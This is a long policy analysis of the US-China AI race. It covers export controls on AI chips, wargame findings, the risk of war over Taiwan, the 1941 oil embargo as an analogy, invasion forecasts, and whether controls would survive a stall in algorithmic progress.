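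As an alternative, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making an attack less useful by making American AI more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets AGI first. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that a rival could monitor a project and wreck it without killing many people. A company or government seems unlikely to agree to that. Hardening has a drawback too, because a rival that can't see into an underground data centre may assume the worst.

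### What do people do in crisis exercises?

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have used role-playing exercises to study how one might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants discussed an unfolding crisis at a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser and recommended what the US president should do. At the start, they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company said it had passed a threshold that it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

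Although the scenario's timeline was about as short as one can be, the participants often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations rather than simply turning to force. They also looked for ways to give American labs access to sensitive or even classified data, and they wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly, including whether the company's system was AGI.

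The participants' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed the first country to get it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered helping American AI in ways that might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

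This agrees well with Burdette and Demelash's framework, since people facing the same 12-month deadline recommended very different things. But the beliefs were the participants' own, and people who already favoured confrontation may have been more inclined to think of AGI as decisive. An experiment that assigned the beliefs at random could show whether they changed the advice. The participants also all advised the American side, and no Chinese team reacted to their choices.

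Another game, Intelligence Rising, does let rivals react to each other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a typical session in which four teams play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. The developers have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the developers say this concern has grown over time. Players also make international agreements, but these are often hard to keep.

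That finding is only about what sometimes happens in the game, and it would be a mistake to turn it into a probability. Because the game is about AI that transforms the world, players accept from the start a premise that a real cabinet would argue about for months. They also play through several years in a few hours, and nobody dies if they start a war. A real president would have generals explaining how few of the targets they could hit, and allies asking for more time. But a real leader could also face pressures that a game leaves out, such as the fear of looking weak.

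Exercises like these can show how a belief might lead to a decision, but the conduct of real governments is better evidence of how many leaders hold that belief. Mazarr notes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on China describe experts who see a gradual contest and no approaching moment of defeat. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s fits this, since a government that won't accept foreign chips to gain a month is unlikely to risk war with the United States for a six-month gain.

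## Would an AI race make war over Taiwan more likely?

An AI race probably makes war over Taiwan more likely, though by less than Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking might suggest. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's best AI chips on the island. The chip conflict could most easily turn into a war there because China also has reasons to attack that have nothing to do with chips. China's government regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's government rejects the claim, and the United States sells it weapons without formally promising to defend it.

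### The silicon shield

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison proposed that chips protect Taiwan, an idea analysts call the silicon shield. It was originally about China's dependence on those chips. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan’s “Silicon Shield”* explains that Chinese electronics companies need them, so a war would be disastrous for China's economy. Taiwan still hopes chips will help protect it. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes Taiwan as betting on advanced chips and drone swarms to deter Beijing.

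People also use "silicon shield" for the theory that the United States would have to defend Taiwan because it depends on the island. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns that this could drag the United States into a war. TSMC is spending $250 billion on ten American plants, and Goldstein worries that the money will work like a bribe. Goldstein sees no reason to fight a nuclear-armed China to protect chip factories.

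The AI boom gives the United States more to lose in Taiwan, while American export controls leave China with less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* concludes that the race has changed the island's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone relies on 150 partners there. If Americans need Taiwan more, they are more likely to fight for it. That should make Beijing more reluctant to attack, but it would also make a small clash harder to contain. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait escalates into war.

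### Do chip controls give China less to lose?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, make the fullest case that chip controls endanger the island. They argue that China has less reason to spare Taiwan's chip factories if it can't buy their best chips. They still expect politics to matter most in Beijing's decision about whether to go to war.

But AI chips are only a small part of what China would lose in a war. Suppose China would lose 100 units in total, 10 of them from losing Taiwanese chips, and 2 of those 10 from losing AI chips. A complete ban on AI chips then lowers the loss from war from 100 to 98. Phones, cars and factory equipment would still need the other chips, and China would still face sanctions, casualties and the risk of nuclear war. Its economy is in poor shape to absorb these losses, with high youth unemployment and a property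 slump.

The economist Samuel Hammond told a congressional hearing in September 2025 that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression". Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* adds that China's leaders might accept a depression if they came out of it far stronger in AI. They might, if they were sure that AGI was close and would decide everything. But China's government turned away hundreds of thousands of H200 chips in 2026, so it doesn't seem to believe that.

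Beijing is also choosing to reduce its dependence on Taiwan's chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. The Council takes this as a sign that Beijing isn't after the factories, since a government planning to seize them would be unlikely to stop its companies from using them. This is a good argument about Beijing's motives, but the proposal would also leave China with less to lose if the factories stopped, so Beijing as well as Washington is weakening the shield.

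Capturing the factories would probably not solve China's chip shortage. The factories need machines, parts and engineers from ASML and other foreign suppliers, who would be unlikely to keep helping. Much of TSMC's advantage also lies in what its own engineers know. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China probably could not win their cooperation after a war, and predicts that the main effect would be that everyone loses access to Taiwanese chips.

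### Would stopping the factories help China catch up?

China might gain even if everyone lost the factories, because the country with the most AI chips has the most to lose when the supply stops. Suppose American companies start with 16 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies with 2.7 million, roughly the current estimates. Each year the Americans add 18 million made in Taiwan and 2 million made at home. The Chinese add 1.5 million made in Taiwan, by one route or another, and 1 million of their own. (The yearly additions are rough guesses.) Two years later, the totals are:

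| What happens | American compute | Chinese compute | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factories keep running | 56 million | 7.7 million | 7.3 |
| The factories stop | 20 million | 4.7 million | 4.3 |
| The factories stop, and China loses the 0.9 million chips it rents abroad | 20 million | 3.8 million | 5.3 |
| The same, and American plants can't finish their chips | 16 million | 3.8 million | 4.2 |

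Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out the problem behind the last row. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, but it has had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

Stopping the factories narrows the compute gap in every case, but it leaves China with far less compute than it would have had in peace, and it doesn't shorten China's lag in time. If hardly anyone is getting new chips, effective compute grows mainly through better algorithms, at about threefold a year, so a 4.3-fold gap means a lag of up to ln(4.3)/ln(3) years, or 16 months. With the factories running, the gap is larger, at 7.3-fold, but the lag is only ten months.

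China would mainly gain a slower race, with more time to build its own chip industry before AGI arrives. How much more time is very uncertain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and another that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If the first estimate is right, a war would give China less than two extra years.

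In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, the Chinese Communist Party considers invading or blockading Taiwan because the United States has so much more compute. In another scenario, China blockades the island in 2034 after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. Both are stories by people who take AGI very seriously, about leaders who have come to take it seriously too. They illustrate how Chinese leaders might come to consider such a war, but they aren't evidence that anyone in Beijing reasons this way.

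### A closing window

If China did want to hurt American AI by stopping Taiwan's chip factories, it would have to do so while the United States still relied on them. Building factories in Arizona therefore makes Taiwan a less useful target in the long run, but gives China a reason to act sooner. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

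The United States may depend on Taiwan's chips for longer than Washington hopes. Trump expects the country to have half of the chipmaking business when he leaves office in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new US plants will make a real difference in time, partly because labour and water are short. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, considers Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future and sees factory permits as another obstacle, according to Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*.

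This decision would depend on how soon Beijing expects AGI, much as the choice of export controls does. New chips take a year or more to improve AI, so a leader who expected AGI within a year would be too late to stop it by attacking factories. A leader who expected it in 2040 would assume that the Americans could rebuild the factories elsewhere by then. The incentive to attack is greatest for a leader who expects AGI in perhaps two to six years and thinks it will be decisive. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent, and suggest that Beijing may be betting that the talk of AGI is hype. They worry that faster progress in American labs could change Beijing's mind.

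The American plants also give Beijing a reason to wait, because the United States will have less reason to fight for Taiwan once it can make its own AI chips. A Chinese leader who wants the island more than he wants to slow American AI might therefore prefer to attack in 2035.

### The oil embargo of 1941

The political scientist Dale Copeland has a theory that explains why dependence on trade sometimes keeps the peace and sometimes doesn't. As Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, set it out, what matters is the trade that leaders expect in future. Let p be the chance that trade stays open, B its benefit, and C the loss from being cut off after coming to rely on it. In a simple version, the expected value of trade is

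pB − (1 − p)C

If B = 20, C = 30 and leaders think trade has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, trade is worth 18 − 3 = 15, and they have a good reason to keep the peace. If they put the chance at 30 per cent, trade is worth 6 − 21 = −15, and they may prefer to fight for secure supplies, even though the country is equally dependent in both cases.

Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It had been at war in China since 1937. It bought half of its crude oil from the United States and a quarter from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, according to the Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025). The United States restricted sales of metal and aviation fuel to Japan. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and then cut off its oil. Japan had at most about two years' supply in storage. Four months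 after the cutoff, it attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized the Dutch oil fields.

Japan's leaders had good reason to think they would lose. According to ThePrint, Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned that American industry guaranteed Japan's eventual defeat. He wanted Japan to reverse its invasion of China and break with Nazi Germany instead. So a government may start a war even when it has good reason to expect defeat.

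People began comparing the chip controls with the oil embargo on Japan almost as soon as Washington introduced them. In October 2022, the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* argued that the controls were necessary but brought war nearer. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* compares the controls to the "ABCD circle" of America, Britain, China and the Dutch that Japan saw closing around it. It also discusses "temporal claustrophobia", a government's feeling that it must fight now or never.

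The comparison with 1941 fails in several ways, most obviously in what a conqueror could take. War on the Rocks points out that Japan could capture an oil field and use the oil, but a conqueror couldn't seize and use a chip supply chain in the same way. Chips also last for years, so a data centre that can't buy new ones can keep running, whereas a navy that runs out of oil has to stop. The measures of 1941 soon ended nearly all American trade with Japan, but the chip controls cover a small part of what China buys, and Washington has licensed the sale of some of the controlled chips. China can also retaliate without force by withholding rare earths, and Japan had nothing comparable. Finally, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which neither side had in 1941.

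The comparison with Japan in the autumn of 1941 holds better for the feeling that time is running out. Beijing might feel the same way if it came to believe that the compute gap would soon make the United States unbeatable. Another similarity is how easily governments misread each other. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, describes how Japan wanted to be self-reliant and the United States took this as a threat to the international order.

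Copeland's theory also implies that progress at Huawei may make war over chips less likely, even though it weakens the American lead. The silicon shield argument implies the opposite, that a China that makes its own chips is more dangerous because it has less to lose. In Copeland's formula, self-reliance lowers C, the loss China would suffer if trade were cut off. With C at 5 instead of 30 and the same 30 per cent chance that trade continues, the value of trade rises from −15 to 2.5, and the pressure to fight disappears. Copeland's version seems the better guide here, because the past four years have given Beijing little reason to trust American supplies.

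It also suggests a problem with using dependence as a deterrent. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, considers a "jet-engine strategy" in which the United States and its partners would restrict chipmaking tools and subsystems so that China had to keep importing finished chips. He acknowledges that this could be costly. In Copeland's terms, the strategy keeps C high, which restrains Beijing only if it expects the imports to continue. Prolonging China's dependence while threatening to cut off the imports would be the most dangerous combination.

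Historical cases can't settle whether the theory is right. In an H-Diplo/ISSF scholars' roundtable, one reviewer of Copeland's later book agreed that leaders worry about future access to markets but had doubts about the theory and how he tested it.

### How likely is a war?

Forecasters mostly think a blockade is more likely than an invasion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) by November 2025, and 90 had answered *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). On Manifold, people bet play money on questions such as *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* The research firm Continuum Economics cut its estimate of the chance of an invasion in 2027 from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, citing the Trump administration's stance. It also considers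 a quarantine, in which China's coastguard would control shipping to the island.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Invasion before 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Full blockade before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Full blockade before 2035 | 70% |
| Manifold | Undated, May 2025 or later | Invasion before 2030 | 32% |
| Continuum Economics | Undated, before 2027 | Invasion in 2027 | 10% |
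| Continuum Economics | Undated, before 2027 | Coastguard quarantine | 20% |

The Metaculus figure for invasion is about 5 per cent a year and the Manifold figure is 8 to 12 per cent, depending on its date, so people who follow the question closely disagree by a factor of about two. The Metaculus forecasts are also older than the latest reports from Washington. On October 1, 2026, Reuters reported that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Xi had reportedly told his armed forces to be ready by 2027, but his purges have left only two active members, himself included, on a military commission that used to have seven. One official compared the difficulty of the operation to that of the Normandy landings.

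The officials also thought Beijing wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. They expected the danger to rise if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth term. The DPP then made large gains in local elections but failed to unseat opposition incumbents in key cities, according to *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026). The gains were surely unwelcome in Beijing, but the 2028 election remains open.

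Others see the military position differently. Admiral Sam Paparo, the top American commander in the Pacific, said in early December that China was growing more confident it could take Taiwan (Altman, 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). He also warned against treating 2027 as a deadline. In March, the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) expected China's new commanders to need a few years to make an attack realistic.

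These assessments are based on purges, elections and military training, and AI hardly figures in them. This is decent evidence that AI isn't yet a major influence on when Beijing might attack, at least in Washington's view. It also fits the Council on Foreign Relations' point that Xi tied his legacy to Taiwan for reasons that predate large language models.

### A war that isn't about AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises AI forecasters for usually assuming that any war over Taiwan would be about AI. War could easily start for other reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. Suppose such a war has a 5 per cent chance of starting each year. If AGI has a one-in-three chance of arriving each year, war comes first about 13 per cent of the time. If that chance is one in thirty, the figure rises to about 60 per cent. Although short timelines may give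 Beijing an extra reason to attack, long timelines leave more years in which a war could start for other reasons.

Such a war would still change the AI race, but China could also change it without invading. Chip factories need a constant supply of electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. The German Marshall Fund (2026) imagines a minor conflict in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports for several weeks and American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. But *Lights Out?*, a CSIS report on 26 wargames, found that a blockade could cause serious hardship by cutting off energy, and that it would be costly and risky for China and could grow into a large war.

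A blockade would also leave the factories standing, so China could bargain over them. Washington might agree to loosen its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, to end the blockade. American leaders who expected AGI soon would probably refuse. Leaders who thought of AI chips as just another export might see such a deal as a small concession to avoid a war, and China could then get the chips it needed for AGI through a crisis that wasn't about AGI.

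## Would chip controls continue if algorithmic progress stalled?

Leaders who no longer expected AGI might give up chip controls in exchange for an end to a blockade, or for a much smaller concession. The strength of the remaining case for controls would depend on what had stalled. If algorithms stopped improving but bigger data centres still produced better AI, chips would matter more than they do now. If AI stopped improving no matter how much anyone spent, the controls would need a purpose other than AGI. Some people predict that chips will stop mattering because algorithms, far from stalling, may improve so fast that a rival needs very few chips.

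### If algorithms stalled but more chips still helped

The lag formula given earlier divides ln(G), where G is the compute gap, by the growth rate of effective compute. That growth has two parts, about 3.3-fold a year from more compute and threefold from better algorithms. If algorithms stop improving, the rate falls from about 2.3 to 1.19, and the same compute gap gives nearly twice the lead:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | China's lag with a sixfold gap | China's lag with a twelvefold gap |
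|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 25 months |
| Threefold a year | 9 months | 13 months |
| Tenfold a year | 6 months | 9 months |

If algorithmic progress stalled, doubling the compute gap would set China back seven months instead of three and a half, because Chinese labs could no longer wait for methods that need less compute. They could still distil American models, so Washington would have more reason to prevent that. Anyone who supports chip controls to keep the United States ahead should therefore want tighter controls after a stall.

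The stall would also delay AGI. Suppose AGI takes a thousand times as much effective compute as the leading lab has at the start of 2027. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI arrives at the start of 2030, but with algorithms frozen it arrives in the autumn of 2032. In the earlier example, a ban on chipmaking equipment adopted in 2027 began to hold back Chinese AI in 2032, so with the stall the ban would start to work shortly before AGI instead of after it.

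But labs probably couldn't keep up 3.3-fold annual growth in compute for that long. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. At that rate, labs would have to spend more than 200 times as much to increase compute a thousandfold by late 2032. If compute only doubled each year, a sixfold gap would give a lead of 31 months, but AGI wouldn't arrive until about 2037, a year before China gets good substitutes in the earlier example. The case for the controls therefore gets stronger only if compute keeps growing quickly.

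### Can algorithms stall on their own?

Much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Combined with the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, they made training about 8 times as efficient. A well-known earlier estimate put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

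Scale seems to explain most of the difference. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the total gain in efficiency is about 3,400-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. A lab that already uses both saves more compute relative to the old methods as it scales up training, even without new algorithms.

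Algorithmic savings that depend on scale don't help a follower catch up. If all of the threefold yearly gain came from scale, a country with a sixth of the leader's chips would get less out of the same algorithms, and its effective compute would be about 1/32 of the leader's. It would then lag by ln(32)/2.3 years, or 18 months, the same as if algorithms had stalled. Chinese models have recently trailed by only four to seven months, so a good part of the progress has probably come from improvements that a follower can adopt at any scale.

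Better data may be the most important of these. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of seven model recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Anyone can download a well-filtered public dataset, whether they are in Beijing or San Francisco.

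Both sets of experiments were tiny by current standards. An H200 could complete Patel and Han's largest training run in about seven hours. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with up to 29 million weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that they extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude.

Barnett's own study seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues. It lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute their inventors used. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations, or 28 hours on one H200. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Compute requirements are growing, and a typical innovation might need 1,000 H100s by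 2028, but China already has the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s.

The two findings are compatible, because inventing a method can take little compute even if benefiting from it takes a lot. Barnett counts only published experiments, but a lab may run many failed ones before each success. Gundlach and colleagues add that some of the best ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale, so a lab with few chips might discard one.

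It is less clear what would happen if AI did the research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. They largely could in one version of its model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Algorithmic progress therefore looks unlikely to stall while compute keeps growing. A slowdown in compute is more likely, and it would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

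### If very few chips were enough

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Training the 100-billion-weight model described earlier takes 17 days on ten thousand H200s. After three years at that rate of progress, about 440 H200s could train an equally good model in the same time. The remote-access rule begins to apply at about 760 H200s, so it would no longer cover a 17-day run to train a model this good, which it covers today.

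Export limits on computers have had this problem before. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer so fast that the US government classed it as a supercomputer and restricted its export, although the government was already raising the limit.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the view of chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, partly because developers now gain so much from more efficient algorithms and better-designed models. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite limited compute.

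*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone get more from the money they already spend. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That let many more people build one, but those who could still spend $1,000 could build something much better. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover each new ability first, and others get it later.

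The bottom row of the table above shows both effects. With tenfold algorithmic growth, China's lag at a twelvefold gap falls from 13 months to 9, but China still has only a twelfth of America's effective compute. Tenfold is also Epoch AI's best guess for current progress when it includes better data and training after the main run, though its range is 2-fold to 50-fold. At a sixfold gap, tenfold growth gives a lag of six months, which fits the recent record better than the nine months in the middle row.

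Whether controls remain useful in such a world depends on Washington's goal. If it wants to keep China from getting AI that can help design a biological weapon, efficiency gains will eventually defeat chip controls. If it wants American cyber defences to stay ahead of Chinese attacks, a relative advantage still helps. Pilz and colleagues note that a small lead can matter a great deal when two sides compete directly. They add that labs increasingly keep their best methods secret, which would give the leader more of the benefit.

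Very efficient algorithms would probably push Washington to control models as well as chips, which it has already done to some extent. The diffusion rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that repealing it left the underlying legal powers in place. A government letter later required a licence for any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreigners anywhere in the world.

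### If all AI progress levelled off

A plateau would help the follower. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a lab gains almost nothing by spending more on them. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. If the best American models hit one, Chinese models would reach the same level a few months or years later, and chip controls could only delay that. But controls would still have other uses:

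| Reason for the controls | If all AI progress levelled off |
|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Gone, unless progress restarts |
| Keeping a lead that self-improvement would widen | Gone |
| Gaining time to make superhuman AI safe | Mostly gone |
| Slowing China's weapons design and intelligence work | Remains |
| Limiting Chinese cyber operations | Remains |
| Limiting surveillance in China | Remains as an aim, but controls would do little |
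| Securing America's own chip supply | Weaker if demand falls |
| Helping American industry | Remains, but companies disagree about what helps |
| Having something to bargain with | Remains, and is also a reason to give controls up |

The military and cyber reasons for chip controls would remain because, even if China's models were equally good, it could run fewer copies of them with fewer chips to search foreign software for flaws or sort through satellite images. The argument is much weaker for surveillance. Pilz and colleagues report that face recognition had already reached error rates as low as one in a thousand on one dataset, so Chinese police have little need for Nvidia's latest chips.

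Chip controls would also remain convenient if algorithmic progress stalled, because it would still be much harder to measure what someone intends to do with an AI system. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives this difficulty as one reason officials rely on chip speeds and cluster sizes.

As for industrial policy, Sullivan and Feldman describe export controls as part of an implicit subsidy to American AI companies, because the controls steer private money to these companies and hold back their strongest competitors. Anthropic benefits, but Nvidia loses sales. Others support controls to secure America's chip supply. The Gain AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. There would be less need for it in a plateau, when American companies might buy fewer chips.

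Many Americans support controls for military reasons. A Reagan Institute poll, reported in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), found that 64 per cent wanted chip trade policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage in advanced AI, while 24 per cent preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. The question didn't mention AGI, so the poll can't show how much of this support would remain if progress stalled. But armies would still have uses for AI that had stopped improving.

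The controls might get narrower, though. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute argued in The Washington Times (2026) that the government should stop concentrating on individual processors, because putting AI to use depends more on scale and reliability than on having the best chip. He would aim controls at very large computing clusters and at military, surveillance and intelligence uses. This approach would suit a stall in algorithmic progress, but it is hard to enforce, because the same chip can be used to plan deliveries for a factory or an army, and a buyer can switch between them without telling anyone.

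### How likely is a stall?

A general stall in the next year or two looks unlikely. Progress sped up in 2026, according to both Amodei and METR's estimate for Anthropic.

Progress may still slow later. Patel and Han note that filtering the same internet text more cleverly can help only so much. If text written by AI turned out to be a poor substitute, the main driver of progress in initial training would stall. They see no particular reason to expect this, and add that many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration in AI without stopping it. Over a decade, the cost of compute seems a bigger obstacle than data.

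Even if progress did stall, the US government might take years to believe it, because AI kept improving after each earlier apparent stall. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines in autumn 2024 declaring that scaling was dead. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people a few months later, as did GPT-5 in August 2025, and MacCarthy wrote in February 2026 that scaling seemed to have hit a wall.

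Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress has really stalled. They expect gloomy headlines in every year with a stall and in half of the years without one. A year of gloomy headlines should then raise their estimate only to 18 per cent. An official who worried about falling behind would probably keep the controls.

### Controls that came before ChatGPT

Several important controls date from before most officials had heard of large language models. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer because it believed Chinese researchers were using such machines for nuclear weapons work. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, after prosecutors accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran and while Washington was warning allies about spying through its 5G equipment. In 2020 it extended the restrictions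 to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, which cut the company off from TSMC. By then the Dutch government, under American pressure, had kept ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China.

None of these decisions depended on a forecast of AGI. The restrictions on Huawei and EUV machines are still in force, though their purposes have changed. People now defend the EUV ban mainly because it limits China's supply of AI chips, but in 2019 the worry was about advanced chips in general. That older reason would still apply if AI progress levelled off.

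Washington also kept its controls on Huawei after they appeared to fail. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone that, as Chatham House notes, the controls had not prevented. That October, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips.

The Cold War provides a much longer record of export controls. From 1950 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of weapons and militarily useful civilian technology to communist countries. CoCom, which eventually had 17 members, was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the agreed lists itself.

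CoCom's members often disagreed about how strict to be. In 1957 Britain, which wanted more trade, stopped applying tougher rules to China than to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the United States eased the rules for China, which it then saw as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Scandals could also lead to tighter controls, much as the Megaspeed affair did in 2026. After the public learned in 1987 that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, CoCom's members promised stricter enforcement.

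Computers changed enormously over CoCom's 44 years, and its members revised their control lists many times as technology advanced. They closed CoCom only in March 1994, more than two years after the rivalry ended with the Soviet Union's collapse. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took over much of the control list, but Russia joined as a founding member and no government could veto another's exports.

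This suggests that chip controls would outlast a stall as long as the United States and China remained rivals. But CoCom faced less commercial pressure than today's controls do, because the Soviet Union was never a large customer for Western computers, whereas China has been one of the chip industry's biggest markets. Today's controls also depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment. If AI progress levelled off, those governments might loosen their controls first, as Britain did in 1957.

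### Congress and the pressure to sell

Trump approved sales of the H200 a few months after some of his advisers had dismissed a rapid take-off, but his administration kept the ban on Nvidia's better chips and on EUV machines. Trade and lobbying influenced the H200 decision at least as much as any forecast, so it is an imperfect test of what would happen if algorithmic progress stalled. Still, it suggests that the US would loosen the controls by a grade or two and keep the rest.

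A plateau would probably also increase the pressure to sell chips to China. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft cut their orders, Nvidia would need other customers just as the argument for refusing got weaker. Nvidia has influenced Congress before, leading a 2025 lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

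In 2026 the lobbying was less successful. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a defence bill that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. The House's final version contains three measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their AI chips stay where the government has authorised them to be. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. By December 9 Congress was on track to pass all three within days.

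The bills had been in the works for months, but lawmakers got behind them because they were angry at Nvidia. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on December 3, the day Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified. Other proposals also rest on military arguments. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a June bill on remote access whose sponsors say they want to keep China from using rented American chips for military AI.

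Controls would be harder to remove if Congress put them into law. Trump was able to repeal the diffusion rule and approve H200 exports without Congress, but he would need its vote to repeal a statute. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on free emigration. It didn't lift that condition from Russia until 2012, although presidents had set the penalties aside for about two decades. Few politicians want to vote for a concession to a rival, even one that would change little in practice.

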